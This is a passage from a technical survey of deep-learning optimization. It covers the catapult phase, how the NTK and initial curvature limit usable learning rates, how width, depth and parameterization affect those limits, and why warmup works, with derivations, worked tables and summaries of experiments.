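With one example, the NTK is a single number:

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) / n

In a wide network, λ starts close to 2. The residual part of the Hessian has eigenvalues ±f/√n, so the sharpness lies within |f|/√n of λ. At width 100 and f = 1, the difference is at most 0.1.

### Two equations for training

One step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

u ← u − (ηf/√n) v

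v ← v − (ηf/√n) u

The new output comes from multiplying out the new u·v. The cross terms contribute −(ηf/√n)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), which equals −ηfλ√n, and the last term contributes (η²f²/n) u·v. Dividing by √n gives

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

The new squared lengths follow in the same way. Their sum changes by −4(ηf/√n) u·v, which equals −4ηf², and by (η²f²/n)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²). Dividing by n gives

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

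Both equations are exact. The 2n individual weights have dropped out, and the whole course of training depends on f, λ, η and n.

If the width is infinite, the terms divided by n vanish. The curvature then stays at λ₀, and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ₀, as in the quadratic model. Training with a learning rate above 2/λ₀ can therefore work only if the width is finite.

### Three ranges of learning rate

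When the learning rate is below 2/λ₀, f shrinks to zero in a number of steps that does not depend on the width n, and λ changes only by an amount of order 1/n. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.

When η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f changes sign at every step and grows, as the quadratic model predicts. Every step also lowers λ, because ηλ − 4 is negative. These reductions are proportional to f²/n, so they are tiny at first and become large once |f| is comparable to √n. Soon λ falls below 2/η, and |f| then shrinks and training converges, a process called the catapult.

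Training converges in this range at any width. Since 2|u·v| is at most ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², |f| is at most λ√n/2, which stays bounded because λ only falls. By the second equation, each step lowers λ by at least (η/n)(4 − ηλ₀)f². Since λ cannot go below zero, the sum of f² over all steps is finite, so f must tend to zero.

When the learning rate η exceeds 4/λ₀, ηλ − 4 is positive, so every step raises λ. The output cannot settle at zero because whenever it is small, the next step multiplies its size by more than 3. The loss and the curvature both diverge.

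The width determines how long the catapult lasts. While λ is still near λ₀, each step multiplies |f| by ηλ₀ − 1, so growing from 1 to √n takes about

t ≈ ln √n / ln(ηλ₀ − 1)

steps. At ηλ₀ = 3, this is about 3 steps for a width of 100 and 10 for a width of a million. Just above the threshold the growth is slower: at ηλ₀ = 2.1, a width of 100 needs about 24 steps. In a network of width 16,000, Lewkowycz and colleagues confirmed that the convergence time grows roughly as the inverse of the distance from 2/λ₀, on both sides of it. The height of the spike depends much more on width than its duration does, since the loss peaks at a value of order n.

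### A worked example

Take n = 100, λ₀ = 2 and f₀ = 1. The two limits are 2/λ₀ = 1 and 4/λ₀ = 2, and η = 1.5 lies halfway between them. The first step multiplies f by 1 − 3 + 0.0225 = −1.9775 and lowers λ by 0.015. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | f | λ | Loss, ½f² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.985 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.925 | 6.98 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.692 | 17.28 |
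| 4 | 4.47 | 0.934 | 9.99 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.155 | 0.02 |

In an infinitely wide network, f would take the values 1, −2, 4, −8, 16, −32. In this network, the loss peaks at step 3, at about 35 times its starting value, and then falls sharply. The curvature drops below 2/η = 1.33 during the fourth step. f starts shrinking on that same step, even though the curvature is still above 1.33 when the step begins, because the term η²f²/n has reached 0.78 and changes the multiplier on f from −1.54 to −0.76. On the fifth step the multiplier is 0.05, which removes nearly all the remaining error. After that, f shrinks by about 23% per step and λ settles near 0.15.

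The stability limit is now 2/0.15, or about 13, up from 1 at the start. At η = 0.9, just below the initial limit, λ would have ended at 1.95, and the limit would hardly have changed.

During the spike, λ approximates the sharpness less accurately. At step 3 the two can differ by up to 0.59, about a third of λ. They agree again once f is close to zero.

With a width of 1, the network has only two weights, so its loss surface can be drawn. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the target 1, which gives the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The minima form a curved valley along w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley floor is w₁² + w₂², which is large far out along either axis and reaches its minimum of 2 at w₁ = w₂ = 1. In a run at η = 0.95 that started on the steep part, the loss rose tenfold within two steps. The weights then converged to a point where the curvature was 2.01,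 just under 2/η = 2.11.

Every minimum of this two-weight network has a curvature of at least 2, so none is stable at a learning rate above 1. In general, a network of width n that fits a target y has a curvature λ of at least 2|y|/√n. This lower bound is small in a wide network, so the catapult can reduce the curvature a lot, but in a narrow network it can make some rates below 4/λ₀ unusable.

### Tests on deep networks

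Lewkowycz and colleagues also analyzed the linear network with many examples and arbitrary targets. At learning rates above 2/λ₀, the training errors grow fastest along the top eigenvector of the NTK and soon line up with it. From then on, the size of the error and the top eigenvalue follow approximately the same two equations, with the same limits. The analysis doesn't extend to deep networks with activation functions, so they treated the limits as predictions to test on those networks.

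They trained wide networks with the squared loss and SGD without momentum, at many learning rates from the same starting weights. They estimated λ₀ by Lanczos iteration on batches of several hundred examples. One network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, and classified MNIST handwritten digits. Another was a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra-wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Both used the ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. The predicted threshold 2/λ₀ was 6.25 for the first network and 0.18 for the second.

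The lower limit held in both. At learning rates below 2/λ₀, λ stayed constant early in training. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss rose and fell again in fewer than ten steps, and λ dropped below 2/η, although in the Wide ResNet it first increased. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested the prediction that a network behaves like a linear model again after the catapult. They trained a network with one hidden layer for ten steps, replaced it with its linear approximation in the weights, and continued training. The approximation's accuracy matched that of the full network for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀.

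The upper limit did not hold for ReLU networks, which kept training at learning rates up to roughly 12/λ₀, or about 37 for the fully connected network and 1.1 for the Wide ResNet. The constant 12 is an empirical fit that varied little with other details of the architecture. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggested that ReLU may reduce curvature through a separate mechanism. For a network with tanh activations, the maximum was close to 4/λ₀. An engineer can therefore estimate the largest usable rate from λ₀, but only after someone has measured the constant for the network's activation function.

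Momentum raises the learning-rate limit for a quadratic loss, but in a ReLU network with momentum 0.9, λ began to change strongly at a learning rate of about 0.7, a tenth of 2/λ₀.

### Where test accuracy peaked

Lewkowycz and colleagues conjectured that networks would generalize best when trained above 2/λ₀, because flatter minima often have better test accuracy. Their results depended partly on how they compared learning rates. When every run had the same number of steps, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked near the maximum rate and fell sharply beyond it, for both a convolutional network and a Wide ResNet. This comparison favors high rates, since a low rate barely moves the weights in a fixed number of steps.

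They therefore repeated the comparison with the number of steps inversely proportional to η, and finished every run at the same low rate. The Wide ResNet still did best above 2/λ₀. The convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum rate and showed no relation to λ. A fully connected network, trained on 512 MNIST images until it classified all of them correctly or reached a cap on training time, did best near 12/λ₀. In these experiments, rates above 2/λ₀ never gave worse accuracy and sometimes gave better, but the convolutional network shows that lower curvature does not always improve accuracy by itself.

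### Proofs for other networks

The 2020 paper proved the catapult only for linear networks. Meltzer, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Catapult dynamics and phase transitions in quadratic nets*, extended the proof to models whose output is a quadratic function of the weights, and to networks with one hidden layer and an activation made of two straight lines that meet at zero. In most of these models, doubling every weight quadruples the output. If θ stands for all the weights and the network trains on the single example with target 0, this scaling alone gives

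‖θₜ₊₁‖² = ‖θₜ‖² + ηfₜ²(ηλₜ − 4)

For the linear network, the equation for ‖θ‖² is the λ equation multiplied by n. In the other models, λ and ‖θ‖² are not proportional, so λ could rise while the weights shrink. Meltzer and colleagues showed that λ never exceeds a constant C times ‖θ‖². If η is below 4/(C‖θ₀‖²), the first step shrinks the weights, which lowers the upper bound on λ, so the next step shrinks them too. The loss then stays finite, because it can diverge only if some weights do.

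The resulting condition is sufficient but often much too strict. For an activation with slope 1 for positive inputs and ½ for negative ones, it guarantees convergence in a wide network only for learning rates up to about 2.5/λ₀. In an experiment with 1,024 hidden units, training still converged at 4.5/λ₀, after the weights first grew. For ReLU, the condition does not cover rates above 2/λ₀, but a separate proof for a single one-dimensional example shows convergence up to 4/λ₀.

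The evidence for ReLU networks at learning rates between 4/λ₀ and 12/λ₀ is still experimental. Meltzer and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and found a change in behavior near 4/λ₀. The weights shrank overall at rates below this value, but at high enough rates above it they ended larger than they started. The higher rates also left more hidden units inactive for a typical image, though the network still classified new images well.

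In the same experiment, the final value of ηλ first fell as the learning rate increased, then rose back to 2, the edge of stability. The linear model cannot reproduce this rise because its curvature never increases at rates below 4/λ₀. It describes the first steps of training and leaves out progressive sharpening, so a learning rate that works through the catapult may still reach a limit later in a long run.

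### Spikes with one example at a time

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the linear network for SGD with one example per step. All targets are zero, and the inputs s differ in size. For an example with input s, the multiplier for f contains ηλs² instead of ηλ, so one example can make the output grow while another makes it shrink. Whether the output grows in a typical run depends on the average of log|1 − ηλ₀s²| over the examples. If this average is positive, a wide network almost certainly has a large spike.

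Suppose ηλ₀ = 3 and there are two equally likely examples, with s² = 1 and s² = 0.1. They multiply f by −2 and 0.7, so one step on each increases its size by a factor of 1.4, and a spike follows. Full-batch gradient descent uses the average s² of 0.55, which gives a multiplier of −0.65, so training is stable at the same learning rate and the catapult is due to noise.

If the second example has s² = 0.2 instead, its multiplier is 0.4 and the pair shrinks f to 0.8 times its size. A spike then occurs only after a run of unlucky draws. Gess and Heydecker proved that the probability of a spike falls only as a power of the width. In this case it is roughly 0.2 at width 10,000 and 0.04 at width 100 million, ignoring constant factors. They also proved that the curvature falls substantially only through large spikes, apart from exponentially unlikely events.

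### Logistic loss

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is called the logistic loss. Its curvature depends on the output as well as the weights, and Lewkowycz and colleagues left this loss for later work. For simple models, the outcome depends on whether the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the inputs classifies every training example correctly.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, trained the two-layer linear network on data that are not separable. In the case they could solve, the same input appears once with each label, so the best output is zero. They proved that, for a range of learning rates, the loss rises and then converges, and λ ends lower than it began. A linear classifier with no hidden layer has no such range, and on the same data its weight oscillates forever above the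 threshold of 8. For separable data, they found no division into three ranges, because the loss has no minimum at any finite weights.

Large steps can work well on separable data, even without a hidden layer. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate the reason with the loss e⁻ˣy². Its curvature in the y direction is 2e⁻ˣ, and one step gives

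x ← x + ηe⁻ˣy²

y ← y(1 − 2ηe⁻ˣ)

When x is below ln η, y flips sign and grows. As y grows, each step increases x by more, and the curvature falls exponentially with x. Once x passes ln η, the oscillation in y dies down. The curvature has no lower limit and x never decreases, so training stabilizes at any learning rate, with no counterpart to the 4/λ₀ limit. In the classification problems that Tarmoun and colleagues analyzed, the ordinary gradient also moves the weights toward flatter regions, and the oscillation speeds this up.

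For a linear classifier on separable data, with inputs of length at most 1, classical theory guarantees a steadily falling loss only for learning rates below 8. Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that gradient descent converges at any constant rate η, after an unstable period whose length they bounded by a multiple of η. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) reduces this bound to a power of ln η for sufficiently large η. The power depends on the data and can be large when the two classes lie close together. With η = 1/ε, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε then grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that large steps also converge, and converge faster, when the loss includes a penalty on weight size. On data that are not separable,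 large steps can leave a linear classifier cycling indefinitely, which agrees with the oscillation Huang and colleagues found.

On separable data, then, λ₀ sets no upper limit on the learning rate of a linear classifier. These proofs do not cover deep networks trained with cross-entropy. Large language models use this loss, and their pretraining runs show loss spikes, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* leaves open whether the spikes are catapults. Other possible causes are brief crossings of the stability threshold and escapes from one basin of the loss surface to another.

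## How width, depth and weight scale set the starting curvature

The limits on the learning rate in the two-layer network are multiples of 1/λ₀, and a network's width, depth and random weight scale largely determine λ₀. In *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2023) proved that the expected λ₀ of a fully connected ReLU network grows no faster than depth times width. They also measured the largest learning rate at which such networks begin to train, and found that it falls more slowly than 1/(depth × width).

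### Kaiming and LeCun initialization

A ReLU unit outputs zero for about half of its inputs, so each layer of such units halves the average squared signal. Kaiming initialization, also called He initialization, corrects for this with a weight variance of 2/n, where n is the number of units feeding into the layer. LeCun initialization uses a variance of 1/n, which leaves the halving uncorrected in a ReLU network, so after 20 layers the average squared signal is about a millionth of what it was.

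*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) defines standard parameterization, the usual practice, as Kaiming initialization with a single learning rate for all weights.

### Rescaling all the weights

In a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output f by cᵏ, one factor of c per layer. Such a function is called homogeneous of degree k. Each derivative with respect to a weight removes one factor of c, so ∇f scales as cᵏ⁻¹ and ∇²f as cᵏ⁻².

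For the squared loss ½(f − y)² with target y, the Hessian on one example is

H = ∇f ∇fᵀ + f∇²f − y∇²f

The first term is the Gauss–Newton part, and the other two make up the residual part. Switching from Kaiming to LeCun initialization halves the variance of the weights, so c = 1/√2. The pieces then shrink as follows:

| Piece | Scales as | 10 weight layers | 30 weight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, f | cᵏ | 1/32 | 1/32,768 |
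| Gauss–Newton part, ∇f ∇fᵀ | c²ᵏ⁻² | 1/512 | 1/540 million |
| Output term, f∇²f | c²ᵏ⁻² | 1/512 | 1/540 million |
| Target term, y∇²f | cᵏ⁻² | 1/16 | 1/16,384 |

In a LeCun network, every piece of the Hessian shrinks exponentially with depth, but the target term shrinks most slowly, so it dominates when the network is deep. Iyer and colleagues' bound on λ₀ shrinks at the same rate as the target term, by a factor of 2^(−L/2) for L hidden layers. In their measurements of LeCun networks, λ₀ also fell exponentially with depth and hardly depended on width.

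The target term also explains why the dominant eigenvalue of the LeCun networks was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in each weight, so the diagonal of ∇²f is zero and its eigenvalues add up to zero. The largest in magnitude can therefore have either sign. In the Kaiming networks, the measured dominant eigenvalues were all positive.

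If the curvature at initialization is close to zero, 2/λ₀ is very large, but a learning rate that large is unusable because the curvature rises as soon as the weights grow. This happened in the one-weight network that started at 0.5.

Networks without activation functions show how sensitive λ₀ is to the weight scale. For a linear network with D weight layers, d units in every layer and weight variance σ², *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives a formula for the expected starting curvature, measured by the trace instead of the largest eigenvalue:

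D · d_out · Tr(Σ) · (dσ²)ᴰ⁻¹

Here d_out is the number of outputs and Tr(Σ) is the summed variance of the inputs. Linear units do not halve the signal, so the neutral choice is dσ² = 1. With 20 layers, a variance 10% above neutral raises the curvature about sixfold, and one 10% below neutral cuts it to about a seventh. At the neutral choice the exponential factor equals 1, so if each of the d inputs has variance 1, the curvature per output is D × d, or depth times width.

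### A bound proportional to depth times width

Iyer and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with Kaiming initialization, one output and the squared loss. If all L hidden layers have widths of order n, then

E|λ₀| ≤ K · n · L · (1 + O(1/n))

where E is the average over random starting weights and K does not depend on width or depth. Here λ₀ stands for the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, so the bound covers the sharpness too.

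The proof bounds the largest eigenvalue without computing eigenvalues, using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a symmetric matrix such as the Hessian, the square of this norm also equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For the two-weight Hessian [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the squared entries add up to 10, which is 3² + 1². The largest eigenvalue can be no more than √10 ≈ 3.16, and it is 3. The bound is close when one eigenvalue dominates, and too high by a factor of √r when r eigenvalues are equally large and the rest are zero.

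To find the average squared norm, Iyer and colleagues worked down the network one layer at a time:

1. They averaged over the random weights of the last layer. The result depends only on the values of the units one layer below, and on the first and second derivatives of those values.
2. They related the same averages at each layer to those at the layer beneath. For each pair of weights, they considered whether both, one or neither of them belonged to the upper layer.
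3. They used the fact that a ReLU unit is active with probability ½, independently of any quantity that stays the same when the weights change sign. Each ReLU therefore halves an average of squares, and the 2 in the Kaiming variance cancels the halving.
4. They solved the resulting recursions. Nothing grows or shrinks exponentially with depth, and the average squared norm is a constant times n²L², plus a correction of order n.

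The Gauss–Newton part for one example has Frobenius norm ‖∇f‖². Each hidden layer adds about n to ‖∇f‖², so with L layers the norm is about nL and its square is about n²L².

Taking the square root gives the bound on λ₀. The average of the classical limit, 2/|λ₀|, is therefore at least a constant divided by nL, so it cannot fall faster than 1/(nL) as networks grow. The theorem does not include a matching lower bound on λ₀. The correction also depends on depth in a way that is not specified in the theorem, so the bound applies to networks that are wide for their depth.

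An earlier calculation had found the top eigenvalue itself for very wide networks. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the Fisher information matrix, which for the squared loss is the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. Suppose the network has one output and T training examples. Its gradients on the different examples all have about the same squared length, g, and any two have about the same inner product, h. Every diagonal entry of the NTK is then g/T and every other entry h/T. The vector of all ones is an eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue

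λ_max = [g + (T − 1)h] / T

With many examples, the top eigenvalue is close to h. It is large because the gradients on different examples overlap, so a weight change in their shared direction moves all the outputs at once. Both g and h are sums over the layers and are proportional to the width. The average eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/width, so the loss surface of a wide network is nearly flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few.

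Karakida and colleagues substituted this eigenvalue into the learning-rate limit for gradient descent with momentum, 2(1+β)/λ_max. The resulting limit falls as 1/(depth × width), and above it gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum with zero loss. The argument assumes that the weights at the minimum have the same distribution as the random starting weights. Training violates this assumption, but in their tests on four-layer networks with momentum 0.9 and squared loss, training diverged above the predicted rate and mostly converged below it, both on artificial data and in one epoch of MNIST.

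### Searching for the largest rate that starts training

Iyer and colleagues did not assume any formula for the limit and measured it directly. They defined the maximal initial learning rate, η*, as the largest constant rate at which a network with given starting weights reaches a threshold accuracy on held-out images. The threshold was the accuracy of a linear classifier, 92.5% on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10. They found η* by binary search:

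1. Set a lower limit of zero and an upper limit by rule of thumb.
2. Train the network from its starting weights at the midpoint of the two limits, for at most ten epochs.
3. If the accuracy reaches the threshold at any point, make the midpoint the new lower limit. Otherwise, make it the new upper limit.
4. Repeat for five rounds and report the last midpoint that succeeded.

Suppose the upper limit is 0.32 and training succeeds up to a learning rate of 0.105. The search tries 0.16 (fails), 0.08 (succeeds), 0.12 (fails), 0.10 (succeeds) and 0.11 (fails), and it returns 0.10. Five rounds locate η* to within 1/32 of the starting interval's width.

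In networks that were wide enough relative to their depth, the choice of threshold hardly affected η*. On MNIST, thresholds of 20% and 80% gave the same η*. In narrower networks, η* fell as the threshold rose. Some MNIST networks trained at η* reached the threshold but later became unstable. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for 50 epochs at η* reached about 50% accuracy, which is reasonable for fully connected networks.

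### How the largest rate scales with size

The main experiments used 11 depths between 5 and 30 layers, 25 random starts for each architecture, and SGD with batches of 128 images. Within each series, Iyer and colleagues held the ratio of width to depth fixed, so at a ratio of 16 the networks ranged from 5 layers of 80 units to 30 layers of 480 units. In sufficiently wide networks, the average of ln η* followed a straight line:

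E[ln η*] = −α ln(depth × width) + constant

At ratios of 8 and above, the exponent α was between 0.69 and 0.76 on both datasets. All the ratios fell on the same line, so η* depends on the product of depth and width and not on how a designer divides it between them. Karakida and colleagues' limit corresponds to α = 1. At a fixed depth, widening the network multiplies the largest learning rate by these factors:

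| Increase in width | α = 1 (theory) | α = 0.7 (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 times | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If a network trains at learning rates up to 0.1, a network twice as wide should train at rates up to 0.062 under the measured law, or 0.05 under the theoretical one.

The first of the law's two conditions is that the network must be wide for its depth. On CIFAR-10, the exponent α dropped to 0.59 at a width-to-depth ratio of 4 and to 0.48 at a ratio of 2, where the points scattered widely around the line. Networks off the line had much smaller η*, and some never beat a linear classifier at any learning rate. On MNIST, α stayed near 0.7 even at a ratio of 3.

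The other condition is that the input layer must train slowly. Iyer and colleagues trained its weights at a hundredth of the learning rate of the other layers, and freezing them gave essentially the same results. When all the layers trained at the same rate, the line bent at small values of depth × width. The general formula for linear networks suggests why. With neutral weight variances and inputs of variance 1, the input layer adds the number of inputs to the curvature per output, while every later layer adds its width. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so in a network with 5 hidden layers of 80 units the input layer contributes 3,072 and all the others together 400. The curvature of such a small network therefore depends mostly on the size of the images.

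Iyer and colleagues had no explanation for the exponent α of 0.7, which depends on the task. It was considerably smaller when the inputs came from two simple normal distributions, one per class. Haas and colleagues later showed that the loss function affects how the largest usable learning rate scales with width. Under standard parameterization, one step of SGD at rate η changes the outputs by an amount proportional to ηn, since the last layer adds up the changes to n weights. If η falls more slowly than 1/n, the outputs therefore grow with width. This makes training diverge under the squared loss, because the gradient grows with the error. Under the cross-entropy loss, the gradient depends only on the predicted probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, so the outputs can grow without destabilizing the rest of the network. Haas and colleagues proved that training with cross-entropy stays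 stable as width grows if η falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

In their experiments, the best learning rate for fully connected networks on MNIST and Transformers on text fell much more slowly than 1/n with width n, commonly as about 1/√n. At 1/√n, doubling the width reduces the best rate by only about 29%. The catapult did not explain the difference from 1/n, because in the two-layer linear network under standard parameterization the largest stable rate still falls as 1/n. The 1/n law also agrees with Karakida and colleagues' experiments, which used the squared loss. Iyer and colleagues' exponent of 0.7 lies between the two laws, but they changed depth and width together, so it does not directly test either.

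### Rates above 2/λ₀ and the early drop in sharpness

Iyer and colleagues also measured λ₀ in the same networks, using the full training set. On both datasets, η* exceeded 2/λ₀ for every random start. No larger fixed multiple of 1/λ₀, such as the 12/λ₀ that Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated for ReLU networks, fits networks of different sizes either. With a fixed multiple, doubling 2/λ₀ would double η*, giving a slope of 1 on a logarithmic plot of the two, but the measured slope was not 1.

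Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, measured how the multiple changes with depth and width. They trained ReLU networks with the squared loss for ten steps at many learning rates, and recorded the lowest rate at which the loss rose above its starting value, the lowest rate at which the sharpness did, and the highest rate at which training did not diverge. For two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the results were:

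| Network | Loss first rises | Sharpness first rises | Highest usable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 512 channels | 2.82/λ₀ | 5.65/λ₀ | 17.14/λ₀ |
| 10 layers, 128 channels | 36.75/λ₀ | 39.39/λ₀ | 48.50/λ₀ |

In the shallow, wide network, the loss rises soon after the learning rate passes 2/λ₀, roughly as the quadratic model predicts. The deep, narrow network trains without any rise in the loss at 18 times that limit. In networks like this, the sharpness drops during the first few steps, before an oscillation can build up. The multiples also varied more between random starts in deeper, narrower networks, so λ₀ is a less reliable guide for them. With cross-entropy, the loss in wide networks began to rise at about 4/λ₀, and the highest usable multiple was lower in narrower networks.

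Iyer and colleagues also saw this drop when they repeated Cohen and colleagues' full-batch runs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, at learning rates from 2/110 to 2/20. Kaiming networks started much sharper than LeCun networks, but their sharpness fell steeply at the start of training. It then rose, or fell more slowly, until it hovered slightly above 2/η. The steep drop occurred even at η = 2/110, where λ₀ was well below the threshold of 110, so it does not require instability, contrary to a claim by Gilmer and colleagues. Iyer and colleagues suggested that the drop may be why η* can exceed 2/λ₀.

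The two-layer linear network shows what can cause the drop. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, analyzed it with a nonzero target y. Writing e for the error f − y, and taking an input of 1, the equation for the curvature becomes

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηeₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4fₜ/eₜ)

If the target is zero, then f/e = 1, which gives the equation for the catapult. For any other target, the curvature falls when ηλ is below 4f/e and rises when it is above. Suppose the target is 1. A network that starts at f = 3 has 4f/e = 6, so its curvature falls at any learning rate below 6/λ. It has to shrink its weights to reach the target, which lowers its curvature. A network that starts at f = 0.1 has 4f/e = −0.44, so its curvature rises at every learning rate. Large starting weights therefore tend to make the curvature fall early in training, while weights that make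 the initial output small tend to make it rise. The change per step is proportional to 1/n, so both effects are weaker in wider networks.

Kalra and colleagues found the same contrast in ReLU networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With standard parameterization and a weight variance of 2/n, the sharpness fell early and never reached 2/η, even after the loss was below 10⁻⁵. With a variance of 0.5/n, it fell, levelled off and then climbed to 2/η. With μP, which starts wide networks with small outputs, the sharpness did not fall early at low learning rates.

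### One network in three parameterizations

Standard parameterization chooses the starting weights so that the activations neither grow nor vanish as the network widens. The maximal update parameterization, μP, also requires that the change in the activations at each step does not depend on width. A third scheme, neural tangent parameterization, is the one in the catapult analysis, with a weight variance that does not depend on width and a factor of 1/√n on each layer's output. With an input of 1 and a target of 0, the two-layer linear network looks like this under each scheme at width n = 100:

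| Parameterization | Output | Weight variances (in, out) | Typical starting output | λ₀ | 2/λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | u·v | 1, 1/n | 1 | 101 | 0.02 |
| Neural tangent | u·v/√n | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| μP | u·v/n | 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 |

Standard and neural tangent parameterization start with the same random outputs, but their starting curvatures λ₀ differ by a factor of 50 because a given change to an output weight in v moves the standard network's output √n times as far. Doubling the width doubles λ₀ under standard parameterization, leaves it unchanged under neural tangent parameterization, and halves it under μP. In μP, the learning rate is also proportional to the width, η = η₀n, so the limit on η₀ stays at 1. Values of λ₀ are therefore comparable only between networks that use the same parameterization.

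When Iyer and colleagues repeated their measurements on deep ReLU networks under neural tangent parameterization, λ₀ now decreased with depth, so 2/λ₀ grew. The measured η* rose with depth at first, then fell. Among the deeper networks, lower initial curvature therefore went with a lower maximum usable learning rate, the opposite of what the quadratic model predicts.

Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, tracked the sharpness, rescaled to match each parameterization's learning rate, throughout training. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the μP curves for different widths nearly coincided, and the best η₀ was the same at every width. Under neural tangent parameterization, the sharpness fell as the width grew, and the best learning rate changed. For the two-layer linear network, they proved that the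 width enters the μP training equations only through the random starting values, whose deviation from the infinite-width case shrinks as 1/√n.

More recent measurements show why λ₀ is a better guide to the learning rate in some parameterizations than in others. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) trained networks on 5,000 MNIST images with the squared loss. Under μP, the sharpness at low learning rates was about the same at widths of 100, 200 and 400, and at higher rates it followed 2/η. With a kernel parameterization, which does not divide the output by the extra factor of √n, sharpness was highest at initialization in each run, so 2/λ₀ was the lowest learning-rate limit given by the quadratic model at any point in training. Under μP, sharpness tends to rise from the start, so a learning rate based on λ₀ can be too high for later steps.

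### Transformers

The starting curvature of a Transformer depends heavily on its normalization layers. In their work on warmup, Kalra and Barkeshli found that a standard Transformer starts with a small output in a flat region of the loss and then sharpens. With the last normalization layer removed, it starts sharp and flattens early in training, like a Kaiming-initialized network.

μP also gives a Transformer a flatter start, but this seems to matter little in practice. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared μP with standard parameterization in language models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The two schemes differ in four ways:

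| Setting | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the last layer's starting weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Embedding learning rate | falls as 1/n | constant |
| Normalization-layer learning rate | falls as 1/n | constant |
| Scaling of attention scores, for head size d | 1/√d | 1/d |

The embedding turns each token into a vector. Of the four settings, only the first affects the random starting weights, and standard parameterization's larger variance there gives it a higher λ₀. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the settings at widths from 128 to 2,048, training each run for 10,000 steps with warmup over the first 20%. They judged each combination by how reliably the best learning rate for small models predicted the best rate for large ones.

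The variance of the last layer made almost no difference, except that μP with the larger variance was unstable at small widths. The proposed explanation is that warmup lowers the sharpness to a level that depends on the peak learning rate, which erases most of the difference in λ₀. The embedding's learning rate mattered far more. Standard parameterization gave noisy results near its best learning rate, and raising the embedding's rate to the μP value removed the noise and made the two schemes perform about equally well. The instability at high learning rates came mainly from a layer that was learning too slowly. Measuring λ₀ could not have revealed this, because changing a layer's learning rate leaves the Hessian at the starting weights unchanged. Each configuration had only one random start, and the largest models had about a billion weights.

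## A residual network without normalization: warmup or better initialization

A residual network that trains easily with normalization layers can diverge within a few steps without them. Gilmer and colleagues used this contrast to study initial curvature, warmup and peak learning rate in networks of practical size. Their main test case was WideResNet 28-10, which has 28 layers, ten times the usual number of channels and about 36 million weights. They removed its batch normalization and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, using SGD with momentum and batches of 1,024 images. After any warmup, the learning rate followed a cosine curve towards zero.

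### The same network with and without warmup

With LeCun initialization and a learning rate of 0.1 from the start, the network diverged within three steps. When Gilmer and colleagues raised the rate from 0 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 steps, or about 20 epochs, the same network trained successfully. The sharpness λ₁ fell gradually, and for much of the warmup it stayed close to 2/η, which falls as the rate rises:

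| Step | Learning rate, η | 2/η |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 200 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 20 |

The match is only approximate because 2/η is the threshold for plain gradient descent, and momentum and batch noise both move it. On the same schedule, λ₁ settled well below 2/η with batches of 32 images and close to it with batches of 2,048.

Gilmer and colleagues use two observations to explain why warmup works. Training diverges when the learning rate is far above 2/λ₁, but when the rate is only slightly above 2/λ₁, training is unstable only until the weights reach a flatter region. A starting learning rate of 0.1 is far above the network's limit. During warmup, the rate exceeds the limit by a little at a time, and each small excess lowers λ₁, which raises the limit and allows the next increase.

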